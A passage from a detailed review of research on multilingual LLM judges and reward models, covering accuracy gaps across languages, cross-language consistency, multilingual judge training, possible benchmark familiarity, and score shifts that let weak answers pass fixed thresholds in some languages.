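GPT-5 was only 1.1 points less accurate in Kazakh than in English, while Qwen3-VL-32B was 7.6 points less accurate and InternVL-3.5-14B 8.7. Qwen3-VL-32B's scores in the 23 languages other than Bengali and Kazakh were all between 66.9% and 70.5%. Without Kazakh, its accuracy would have looked almost as steady across languages as that of the commercial judges.

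Laskar and colleagues write that most judges did worst in Kazakh, but in their results Kazakh had the lowest or joint lowest score for 11 of the 22 judges, which is half. Several of the other judges scored close to or below 50% in every language, so how the languages rank for those judges means little.

Two more sets of pairs show the same weakness. In the first, which has questions about charts, Kazakh was the worst language for 10 of 15 open models. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so accuracy on this set means agreement with GPT-5. The second, which Laskar and colleagues built mainly for training judges, produced some of the largest drops. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 63.2% in English to 52.1% in Kazakh, nearly the level of guessing, while GPT-5-Mini's fell only from 71.3% to 70.7%.

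Poor Kazakh translations could account for part of these drops, but reversed labels can account for little of them. If GPT-5 judges Kazakh no better than English, its 1.1-point loss implies that translation reversed at most about 1.7% of the labels, which would lower Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 0.7 points. Even if sampling error makes this estimate half the true rate, most of Qwen's 7.6-point loss must have another cause. Clumsy wording that leaves the label correct might still lower Qwen's accuracy more than GPT-5's.

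Judges may also rely more on answer order in languages they understand less well. Laskar and colleagues measure position bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy when the two answers swap places. For the InternVL-3.5 family, this difference averaged 15.8 in English and 31.2 in other languages. Gemma 3's average rose from 5.1 to 10.0, and Qwen3-VL's from 11.0 to 14.4. A judge that always picked the first answer would be right half the time when tested in both orders, so more reliance on order pulls accuracy towards 50%.

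*MM-JudgeBench* provides limited evidence about low-resource languages. Laskar and colleagues describe only Kazakh as low-resource, and Bengali is in Joshi class 3, like Greek and Hebrew. The drop in accuracy could also be larger in text-only judging, since the judges here could check the answers against an image.

### Whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, by Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu, gives judges the same content in each language and compares their verdicts to find differences between languages that accuracy can hide.

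Fu and Liu tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three open models as judges on five parallel datasets covering reading questions, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Together the datasets include 25 languages, though none has all 25. The judges scored each answer directly, either marking it correct or incorrect or grading it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so an ideal judge would mark each one correct or give it a 5.

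To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. They report an average of about 0.3, but their individual results average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent overall and had the highest single result, a kappa of 0.54 on summaries.

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts should be "correct", so these values may be less alarming than they look. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers to reading questions. At that rate, the verdicts in two languages would agree on 95.4% of items by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that they agreed on 96.1%. The last column below gives the same calculation for other results.

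| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

The highest kappa came from a test in which GPT-4o rejected a third of the reference summaries, usually the same ones in each language. Fu and Liu suspect that it applied a stricter standard. They warn that a judge can be highly consistent because its verdicts are uniformly wrong, and they found no stable relationship between accuracy and kappa across the five tasks.

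The test contained no wrong answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would have had perfect accuracy. The test can therefore show that a judge is too harsh in Thai, but not that it is too lenient. Llama 3.3's results are still concerning, because its verdicts on the same question and answer differed between two languages about three times in ten.

Consistency also varied by language. On reading questions, the judges' German and Spanish verdicts agreed with their English verdicts with a kappa between 0.30 and 0.61. On mathematics, the kappa between one judge's Telugu and English verdicts was 0.002, meaning they agreed almost no more often than expected by chance. This fits the idea that judges are less reliable in languages with less data, but the judges were also much less consistent on mathematics in general.

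Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On translation, among versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya Expanse, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, was more consistent on average than Llama 3.3 and GPT-3.5, but less consistent than GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped a little, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions. A majority vote of the three open models usually beat the least consistent of them, but it beat the most consistent in only two of ten comparisons.

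### Separating the possible causes

Gureja and colleagues found higher scores in languages with more data, in the Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and in the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families. They examined these features separately, but the features overlap. Most of the test's Indo-European languages use the Latin script, as do all but one of the class 5 languages. The next table divides M-RewardBench's 22 language columns by class and script, with Chinese in class 4. Each figure is an average over all 23 evaluators.

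| Joshi class | Latin or Cyrillic script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.1% (3 languages) | 67.4% (Japanese) |
| 4 | 68.7% (8 languages) | 65.8% (4 languages) |
| 3 | 68.5% (3 languages) | 65.1% (3 languages) |

Within the same class, languages in other scripts score about 3 points lower. Within the same group of scripts, class 3 languages score about 2 points lower than class 5 languages. Script therefore predicts accuracy at least as well as Joshi class. One possible reason is that language models split text into pieces before processing it and often cut words in less common scripts into many small fragments. Laskar and colleagues think this probably contributes to the differences they found.

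Part of the script effect may be due to the amount of training data, which the Joshi classes measure only roughly. Hindi is in a higher Joshi class than Indonesian but has far less text in Common Crawl, and its average is lower (64.7% versus 68.6%).

Language family explains less of the variation in accuracy than script does. Portuguese, which has the highest accuracy, and Persian, which has the lowest, are both Indo-European. Greek, Hindi and Persian, which are Indo-European but don't use the Latin script, average 64.6%, while Indonesian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which use the Latin script but belong to other families, average 67.4%. The low score for the Turkic family is the score for Turkish, the only Turkic language in the test.

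Comparing two evaluators on the same translated pairs gives stronger evidence about the role of training. URM, built on Llama 3.1, scored 64.0% in Hebrew and 73.3% in Greek, while BTRM, built on Qwen 2, scored 70.3% in Hebrew and 60.5% in Greek. If the Hebrew pairs were harder or their translations worse, both evaluators should have done worse in Hebrew. The reversal must come from the evaluators, most likely from their training data or how they split text into tokens.

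Kazakh is a similar case. It is related to Turkish and usually written in Cyrillic, like Russian, but Qwen3-VL-32B scored 62.0% in Kazakh, compared with 66.9% in Turkish and 70.2% in Russian. Language family and script don't explain the lower score, so the likely reasons are a shortage of Kazakh training data or poorer translation.

Such comparisons are only suggestive, because languages differ in many ways at once. Each cause would need a test that changes it and leaves the others alone:

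| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The amount of text in the language used in training | The model's size, training method and test items |
| Script | The letters, for example Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin letters | The language, content and evaluator |
| Language family | The language, choosing relatives and non-relatives of a well-resourced language | The amount of data, script and test items |
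| Translation quality | The translator, including a professional human one | The items, languages and evaluators |
| Item difficulty | The items, within one language | The language and evaluators |

The translation experiments by Gureja and colleagues and by Laskar and colleagues follow the fourth row, except that neither used a human translator. A test of training data would be the most expensive, because it would require training several versions of the same model. The script test is cheap, but its results could mislead. A model has probably seen less Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari, so changing the script also changes how familiar the text is. Nobody can change a language's family, so pairs such as Galician and Basque are about the best available evidence on whether family affects accuracy.

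A low score on a machine-translated test like M-RewardBench can reflect poor translation or the evaluator's weak grasp of the language. MM-Eval's linguistics items avoid translation errors but vary in difficulty. Running both kinds of test doesn't solve this, because the size of each test's error is unknown and one may overstate accuracy while the other understates it.

### What would settle the size of the drop

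The most useful new test would be one in which professional translators put the same set of prompts, each with its right and wrong answers, into languages from Joshi classes 0 to 2, such as Bhojpuri, Zulu and Irish. The wrong answers would then be equally wrong in every language, which was not guaranteed in MM-Eval's reasoning section.

Native speakers of each language would also need to choose the better answer in every pair without seeing the label. English speakers would do the same with the original pairs, a step that M-RewardBench's check did not include. If the English speakers disagreed with 5% of the labels and the Zulu speakers with 8%, researchers could estimate how much of an evaluator's drop in accuracy came from labels that translation had made wrong.

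The test would need more pairs than MM-Eval has in most languages. If an evaluator gets 10% of pairs right in one language and wrong in the other, detecting a 3-point drop with 80% probability would take about 870 pairs. Some could come from existing material such as Belebele, whose human translations Son and colleagues have already used to compare the scores that evaluators give in 122 languages. But they used only 50 items per language and deliberately kept the task easy, so their test would not be large or hard enough to measure a drop this small.

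Finally, researchers could run the same evaluators on a machine translation of the pairs. If an evaluator scored 80% in English, 79% on the human Zulu translation and 70% on the machine version, most of the apparent drop would come from the machine translation. If it scored 70% on both Zulu versions and native speakers still agreed with the labels, the evaluator would be worse at judging Zulu than English.

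## Whether newer and specially trained judges close the gap

Developers can improve an evaluator's judgement of text in a language like Basque in two ways. They can train a strong multilingual model to judge in English, where preference data is plentiful, and hope the skill carries over, or they can train it on examples of judging in Basque. The English route is far cheaper because the same dataset can be used for every language. So far, the choice of base model has affected benchmark scores more than the language of the training data has. However, most of the non-English training examples were machine-translated or machine-generated, so the value of preferences from native speakers remains largely untested.

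### English reward models in other languages

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained on English data with reward models trained on translations of that data. They took 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model for each of the five languages from each of two 3-billion-parameter base models. They tested the reward models on their own translation of RewardBench, not on M-RewardBench.

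| Test language | Llama 3.2, English data | Llama 3.2, translated data | Qwen 2.5, English data | Qwen 2.5, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Italian | 79.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Korean | 71.6 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Chinese | 70.2 | 65.6 | 72.2 | 69.4 |

Models trained on English data scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 4 points on average. Much of the advantage came from the reasoning section. The Llama model trained on Chinese data got 52.6% of the Chinese reasoning pairs right, little better than guessing, while the one trained on English got 79.3%. In Chinese chat, the model trained on Chinese data did better, with 68.7% against 54.7%. Without the reasoning section, the average advantage of English data falls to 1.5 points, and in Chinese it becomes a disadvantage of about 2.

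Hong and colleagues think that English training disturbs the base model least. To test this, they gave each reward model the same text in five languages and put its five internal representations into a matrix. The singular values σ1 to σ5 of that matrix measure how far the representations spread out in different directions. If σ1 is the largest, then

f = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + σ3 + σ4 + σ5)

is 1 when all five representations point the same way and 0.2 when they spread equally in five directions. The models trained on English stayed closest to the base model's value, while those trained on Korean moved furthest towards 1. On this account, Korean training erases distinctions between languages that the base model had learned, and the reward model then generalises less well.

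A simpler explanation may be the quality of the translations, since only the English pairs were originals. If translation garbled code and worked solutions, it would do the most harm in reasoning, where the translated data did worst. Training another model on English pairs translated into Korean and back would have helped separate the two explanations.

The translated test was probably rough as well. GPT-4o scored an average of 10 points lower in the four other languages than in English, whereas no judge lost more than 6 points on M-RewardBench.

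### How newer models score

*CroCo*, a 2026 paper on preference training, gives M-RewardBench scores for two newer evaluators. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a reward model built on a multilingual base model and trained only on English preferences. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a general language model used as a judge. The six European languages in the table are German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese.

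| Evaluator | Average, six European languages | Average, 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | 80.2 | 78.9 |

Skywork's score is good evidence that English training can carry over to other languages. In 2024, classifier models like it lost more than 8 points on average outside English, but Skywork beats GPT-4 Turbo by nearly 5 points without any preference data in other languages. Its skill carries over less well outside the six European languages, where the averages imply a score of about 87%, over 3 points lower, while Qwen3.6 loses less than 1 point. Newer models also don't always score well, since Magistral, from 2025, does worse than GPT-4 Turbo.

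*CroCo* also used Skywork's scores to select training pairs for two language models in seven languages. On tests with answer keys, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings, by at most 3.6 points, while the other model, with 3 billion parameters, hardly changed. The scores were evidently useful, but *CroCo* didn't measure how well Skywork ranked answers in each language.

*CroCo* has no MM-Eval scores, and scores on either benchmark are hard to find for the leading commercial models of 2026. The judge that Zhang and colleagues trained to ignore translationese has the best 2026 results on both benchmarks in the research discussed here.

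### M-Prometheus and the value of untranslated data

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, trained judges on examples in several languages. They started with an English collection of graded answers and comparisons, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new prompts and answers directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, aiming each answer at a grade from 1 to 5. This gave 10,000 graded answers and 10,000 pairs per language. No native speakers wrote this data, although the researchers call it "natively multilingual". They added 80,000 graded translations.

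The table compares the finished judges with the Qwen2.5 models they started from.

| Size | MM-Eval, before | MM-Eval, after | M-RewardBench, before | M-RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 57.9 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| 7 billion | 66.1 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| 14 billion | 68.2 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.5 |

The largest M-Prometheus judge gained 9 points on MM-Eval but lost a point on M-RewardBench and nearly 3 on the English RewardBench. These judges were particularly strong on safety, linguistics and language mixing. In a separate experiment, adding the graded translations to English data made a judge better at detecting mixed languages, a skill that only MM-Eval tests.

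The size of these gains is uncertain, because another team got very different scores for the same starting model. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 78.0% on MM-Eval and 77.2% on M-RewardBench. Compared with those scores, M-Prometheus is 0.7 points lower on MM-Eval and 2.3 points higher on M-RewardBench, which reverses both conclusions. The teams probably used different prompts or ways of averaging. A gain of a few points is only convincing if the same team tested both models in the same way.

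Pombal and colleagues did so when they trained the 7-billion model on different data. The last column gives results from a best-of-N test in French, Chinese and Hindi, in which the judge picked one of 30 answers from a small model. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the chosen answer with the model's ordinary answer. The score is how often the chosen answer is expected to win, so 50% means no improvement.

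| Training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.6 | 78.2 | 61.4 |
| English and translations into three languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| English and new text in three languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 68.7 |

The new text barely changed the MM-Eval score and lowered the M-RewardBench score, but it raised the win rate by 7 points. This is the best evidence in the study for training judges in other languages, although it depends on Llama's ability to judge those languages. Expanding from three languages to five lowered the win rate to 66.1%, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the number of languages.

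Changing the base model had a larger effect on benchmark scores. With the same English training data, replacing Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 7B added 10 points on MM-Eval and 14 on M-RewardBench. Aya Expanse and EuroLLM, which were designed to be multilingual, made worse judges than Qwen on both benchmarks.

### mR3 and its 72 languages

Anugraha and colleagues used many more languages, training their mR3 judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The examples included human preferences and questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, wrote the reasoning that the judges learned to imitate. The team kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B got it right in every combination of languages they tried and the smaller GPT-OSS model failed at least once in five attempts. They trained the judges on the easiest examples first.

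The next table includes R3, an earlier judge that learned only from English examples.

| Judge | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | Difference | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.04 | 84.51 | 3.53 | 80.07 |
| mR3, from Qwen3-4B | 89.74 | 87.61 | 2.13 | 82.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.72 | 88.46 | 1.26 | 84.33 |
| R3, from Qwen3-14B | 91.00 | 88.07 | 2.93 | 84.04 |
| mR3, from Qwen3-14B | 90.79 | 89.18 | 1.61 | 86.05 |

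Multilingual training improved both models, but it closed the gap with English for only the smaller one. The 14-billion-parameter model improved more in English than in other languages, so its gap grew slightly. The differences are approximate because the two tests don't contain exactly the same items. Using the larger base model added 4 points on M-RewardBench, more than the training added to either model.

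Training on English data improved R3's English score while its scores on the multilingual tests fell slightly, which supports the case for multilingual data. However, R3 was trained on only about 4,000 examples, so it differs from mR3 in the amount of training data as well as the languages.

### Which language the judge should use

A judge of Basque answers can get its instructions and grading criteria in Basque or English, and can write its reasoning in either. Anugraha and colleagues trained versions of mR3 with both instructions and reasoning in English, with instructions in the language of the answers but reasoning in English, and with both in the language of the answers. Using English for both gave the best accuracy. Using the language of the answers for both gave the worst, but it improved the most with training and became more accurate than the untrained model was in English.

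A judge's reasoning matters as well as its accuracy, because a Telugu speaker may want to read why it rejected an answer. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the judges' reasoning in their own languages from 1 to 3. For factual correctness, mR3 averaged 2.78 and the untrained Qwen3-14B averaged 2.06.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, the 2026 study of English, Spanish and Basque, also found that English criteria worked better on its main test. When the test criteria were in English, judges trained with English criteria reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference grades, compared with 0.56 for judges trained with translated criteria. Keeping the criteria in English therefore seems a sensible default, and it avoids the need to translate them.

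### Training for Spanish and Basque

The Basque experiments compared two judges with 8 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary Llama model trained on 100,000 graded English answers translated into Basque. The other was Latxa, a version of Llama already adapted to Basque, trained on the English originals. Latxa's grades for Basque answers had a correlation of 0.76 with the reference grades, compared with 0.72 for Llama's. A judge apparently gains more from knowing Basque well than from seeing grading examples in Basque.

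For Basque, training on all three languages together worked better than training on Basque alone. Averaged over the 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.57 without training, 0.72 with Basque data and 0.77 with the combined data, which was three times as large as the Basque data.

The team measured these gains on RECON, a test whose answers and grades GPT-4o generated in much the same way as the training data. They also used FLASK, which has 2,000 items graded by people. The table shows the correlations for the 70-billion-parameter version of Latxa before and after training on the combined data.

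| Language | RECON, before | RECON, after | FLASK, before | FLASK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The training made the judge better at predicting GPT-4o's intended grades but worse at predicting human ones. Its predictions of human grades got worse in English too, so translation can't be the main cause. With each pass through the training data, the judge gave more answers the top grade. Another table in the paper has slightly lower FLASK figures for the untrained model, but the trained one is still worse in every language.

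Special training improved the small judges on FLASK, with the 8-billion-parameter Latxa rising from 0.21 to 0.31 in Basque, but they still scored below the 70-billion-parameter model without that training. GPT-5.2, also without special training, scored highest, at 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. For a new kind of task, a large general model therefore looks safer than a judge trained on a similar task.

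### Using disagreement between languages

A judge with a higher benchmark average may still give different verdicts on the same answer in Thai and German. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that neither model size nor multilingual training directly improved consistency, although the multilingual model it tested was a general model that had not been trained as a judge.

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, try to use the inconsistency. Their method, SEMJ, needs no training. The judge translates an item into several languages, and in each one decides separately whether the answer is correct and briefly explains why. If the verdicts disagree, the judge reads all the verdicts and explanations and decides again, for up to three rounds. The process stops once more than 80% of language pairs have the same verdict. With four languages there are six pairs, and a single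 dissenting verdict lowers the share to 50%, so the verdicts must be unanimous to meet the threshold.

Fu and Lu motivate the method by showing that at least one verdict is more likely to be right as they add languages. This is weak evidence, because whenever one verdict is "correct" and another is "incorrect", one of them has to be right. A judge that guessed independently in four languages would be right at least once 94% of the time.

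The accuracy results are more persuasive. SEMJ raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 3.7 points across six test sets. Having the judge reconsider in a single language raised it by only 1.4 points, so the other languages seem to account for part of the gain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 gained between 2 and 3 points on two of the sets. A simple majority vote across languages was much less reliable and lowered Qwen's accuracy on one set from 58.6% to 49.0%.

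Fu and Lu also report better consistency, with kappa rising from 0.22 to 0.39 on one set, but their kappa values are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right on 94.6% of items in a set where about half the answers were correct. If the items were the same in every language, its kappa should be at least 0.78, yet they report 0.29. They may have calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right instead of from the verdicts themselves.

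All these questions have an answer key, so they don't test whether a second look would help a judge choose the more natural of two Basque replies.

### Better judging or familiarity with the test

M-RewardBench has been public since October 2024, and its English original, RewardBench, for longer. Training on the English pairs might also raise a model's score on their Greek translations, since translation keeps the question, the numbers and the code. Developers may also choose the version of a model that scores best on RewardBench, which can raise scores without any item entering the training data. Anugraha and colleagues used M-RewardBench prompts to train a chat model, though not their judge, and removed duplicates to avoid leaks.

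In their results, accuracy rose between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B by 11.3 points on M-RewardBench, 9.1 on RewardBench, 6.3 on MM-Eval and 3.2 on IndoPref, an Indonesian preference test. The gain was smaller on MM-Eval and IndoPref, which don't derive from RewardBench, as we would expect if some of it came from familiarity with RewardBench. But Qwen3 can also reason at length before it answers, which helps most with mathematics and code, and these make up half of M-RewardBench, so we can't separate the two explanations using these scores.

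The labels also limit what high scores can show. Qwen3.6 agrees with 91.5% of the Spanish labels, a higher rate than Spanish speakers reached when they first checked a sample. It may be better than people at finding bugs, or it may have learned patterns in the benchmark that don't match how Spanish speakers judge. Speakers still disputed a few labels after the revision, so an evaluator that scores above 90% has little room left to show real improvement.

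The kind of training data can matter too. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, training on new text in three languages beat training on translated text on every measure except M-RewardBench, where translated text led by 1.4 points. A judge trained on translations may partly be learning to handle translations. The RECON and FLASK results show a related problem: training on data that resembled one test raised the judge's score on that test but made it worse at predicting people's grades.

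### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would train the same base model separately on equal numbers of English preferences, machine translations of those preferences into Basque, and preferences collected from native Basque speakers. A fourth version, trained on native speakers' preferences in another language, would show whether any gain comes from Basque data specifically or from adding any second language. The experiment would be repeated with a weak base model and a strong one. The advantage of Basque data should shrink in the stronger model if English skill carries over as base models improve, and remain if judges need examples in each language.

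The test pairs would have to be new and unpublished, and native speakers would have to write the prompts and choose the better answers. If exactly one of two judges is right on 10% of pairs, detecting a 2-point advantage with 80% probability takes about 1,950 pairs per language. MM-Eval has far fewer than that in every language, and many of the gains reported so far are smaller than 2 points.

Testing for familiarity would be easier. Researchers could write new pairs of the same kinds as those in M-RewardBench, translate them the same way, and run an old and a new evaluator on them. Qwen3.6 leads GPT-4 Turbo by about 7 points on the public pairs. If it kept that lead on the new pairs, familiarity would be an unlikely explanation for its progress, but if the lead fell to 3 points, more than half of the apparent improvement would be specific to the public test.

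## Whether ranking accuracy hides differences in scores between languages

An evaluator that ranks 90% of M-RewardBench pairs correctly may still give the same answer a higher score in Hindi than in English. This matters whenever people use the score itself, for example in a safety filter that blocks every answer below a fixed score. Tests on parallel text show that scores differ between languages, and that poor answers tend to get higher scores in languages with less data. It is less clear whether evaluators score all answers higher in those languages or are just worse at telling good answers from bad.

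### Why a shift leaves the ranking unchanged

Pairwise accuracy and Bradley-Terry training both depend only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. If a reward model adds a constant to every score in Hindi, the constant cancels in every Hindi pair, so the rankings stay the same and training doesn't correct it. The reward model keeps whatever offset its base model and the rest of its training produce. Pairs that compare an English answer with a Hindi one would constrain the offset, because it wouldn't cancel.

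Suppose a reward model scores four pairs of answers in English and scores the Hindi translation of each answer 1.5 points higher. A chatbot shows an answer only if it scores above 2.

| Pair | English, chosen | English, rejected | Hindi, chosen | Hindi, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

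Pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages. But only two of the eight English answers pass, both good, while six of the eight Hindi answers pass, including two bad ones. With a threshold of 3.5 for Hindi, the chatbot would make the same decisions in both languages.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues looked for score shifts between languages in July 2026. They took 100 items from each of RewardBench's four sections, in English and the other languages of M-RewardBench, and had four LLM judges and four reward models score answers one at a time. They analysed only the scores of the rejected answers, which varied more and were less likely to reach the top of the scale.

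The table shows average scores for nine of the 23 languages. The judges graded from 1 to 5. The reward models use different units, so their scores are standardised, and only the differences between languages are meaningful.

| Language | Judges, all sections | Judges, safety | Reward models, all sections | Reward models, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 2.91 | 0.22 | −1.02 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 2.79 | 0.54 | −0.69 |
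| Japanese | 3.46 | 2.70 | −0.14 | −1.57 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 2.54 | 0.29 | −1.02 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 2.43 | 0.21 | −1.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | 2.59 | −0.38 | −2.03 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | 2.56 | −0.38 | −1.84 |
| English | 3.25 | 2.59 | −0.54 | −2.15 |
| Italian | 3.20 | 2.48 | −0.07 | −1.54 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the judges' scores shift by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages, with averages from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. For the reward models, the rank correlation (Spearman's) between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. A value of −1 would mean that a language with less text always scored higher. The relationship was weaker for the judges.

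Script may explain the judges' grades just as well as the amount of data does. All ten languages in non-Latin scripts averaged at least 3.33, while 11 of the 13 in Latin script averaged 3.32 or less. Japanese, which is in the highest Joshi class, got higher grades than Indonesian. Script explains less of the reward models' scores, since Chinese scored near the bottom. All of these languages have plenty of text, so we can infer little from the results about languages with less, such as Swahili.

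The score shifts between languages are small compared with the differences between answers. The published significance tests imply that language accounts for 0.6% to 6.5% of the variation in scores, with the judge Aya Expanse at the low end and the Llama version of the reward model Skywork at the high end. The evaluators also agree only roughly on which languages score higher. The languages' average scores had a correlation of 0.59 for two reward models built on the same Llama model, but close to zero for some other pairs.

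The judges got their instructions in the language of the answer, so a translated instruction could itself have made a judge more lenient. The language of the prompt can have a large effect on grades. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judges grade the same software with prompts in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's average grade was 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Translated instructions can't explain the shift in the reward models' scores, however, because the reward models got no instructions.

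### What a single threshold does

A modest shift in scores can push many answers over a threshold. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold at the median score for each evaluator and section, and applied it to every language. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 33 percentage points over the four sections and reached 43 in hard chat. These figures appear to be averages over the four reward models, because one model had a gap larger than 43 points in safety.

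That reward model was the Llama version of Skywork. In safety, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the chosen answer challenges the premise and the rejected answer takes it as true. Skywork ranked the two correctly in both languages, but the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

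The two-thirds figure doesn't estimate how many harmful Ukrainian answers would get through a real filter, because a filter would normally have a stricter threshold than the median. About a third of the rejected answers in RewardBench's full safety section are also needless refusals rather than harmful answers. The four judges showed no consistent leniency on safety, where they graded English answers higher than Hebrew or Ukrainian ones.

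Zhou and colleagues say that evaluators with these gaps have more than 90% pairwise accuracy. In their own results, only one of the eight averages above 90%, and the reward model URM gets just 56% of the Hebrew chat pairs right. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore reveal some problems, but not their full size. Skywork's accuracy on safety differed by 6 points between English (93%) and Ukrainian (87%), while its acceptance rate differed by 44 points.

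### Two newer judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on two of the sections. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average grades, the rank correlation with the amount of data, and the gap in acceptance rates.

| Judge | Section | Difference in average grade | Correlation | Acceptance gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
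| GPT-4.1-mini | Hard chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hard chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 both gave higher grades in languages with less data, and in this study the pattern extended to safety. Qwen3 was less consistent, even though it reasoned before answering. Both models date from 2025, and neither was its developer's largest at the time, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges, so the strongest judges of 2026 may behave differently.

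### Whether uncertainty raises the scores

Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators are more lenient when they are less certain what good text looks like. They measured this uncertainty by total surprisal, which is the sum, rather than the average, of the surprisal of all the tokens in an answer. They calculated it with the language model underlying each reward model.

Languages with higher totals tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the reward models taken together. But for individual reward models and sections, the correlation averaged only 0.38 and was as low as −0.66.

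Total surprisal is a doubtful measure of uncertainty because it also grows with the number of tokens, and language models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. With the Llama model under URM, the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was almost the same (33.97 and 33.52), so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens. The per-token values also look wrong. A model that gave each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 possible tokens the same probability would have a value of about 11.8, so values above 33 would be far worse than guessing.

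Another of their measures, which doesn't depend on token probabilities, is how much a judge's assessments differ in meaning when it assesses the same answer five times. For both judges tested this way, languages with more varied assessments got higher grades, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1. This is better evidence that uncertainty plays a part, although something else about those languages could cause both the variation and the higher grades.

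Uncertainty doesn't seem to fully explain the shift. Knowing an answer's language significantly improved predictions of its score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and section, even after accounting for total surprisal. Within a single language, more surprising answers didn't consistently score higher, and URM gave them lower scores in all 23 languages in the hard chat section. But since these tests also use total surprisal, they may mainly show that the number of tokens doesn't explain the shift.

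### Good answers lower, bad answers higher

In MM-Eval's 122-language set, Son and colleagues gave evaluators the same 50 items from Belebele in every language. Each prompt asks for an example of a reading test. The good answer is a real test, and the bad answer combines a passage, a question and answer choices from different tests.

GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus 2 and the reward model Skywork gave good answers lower scores and bad answers higher scores in languages with less data.

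Two examples suggest that Prometheus 2 sometimes couldn't read the text. It gave a real test about early humans walking upright a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, on the grounds that the question was about a device's battery life. It gave a jumbled test with a passage about courier companies a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, where it credited the passage for its discussion of library services.

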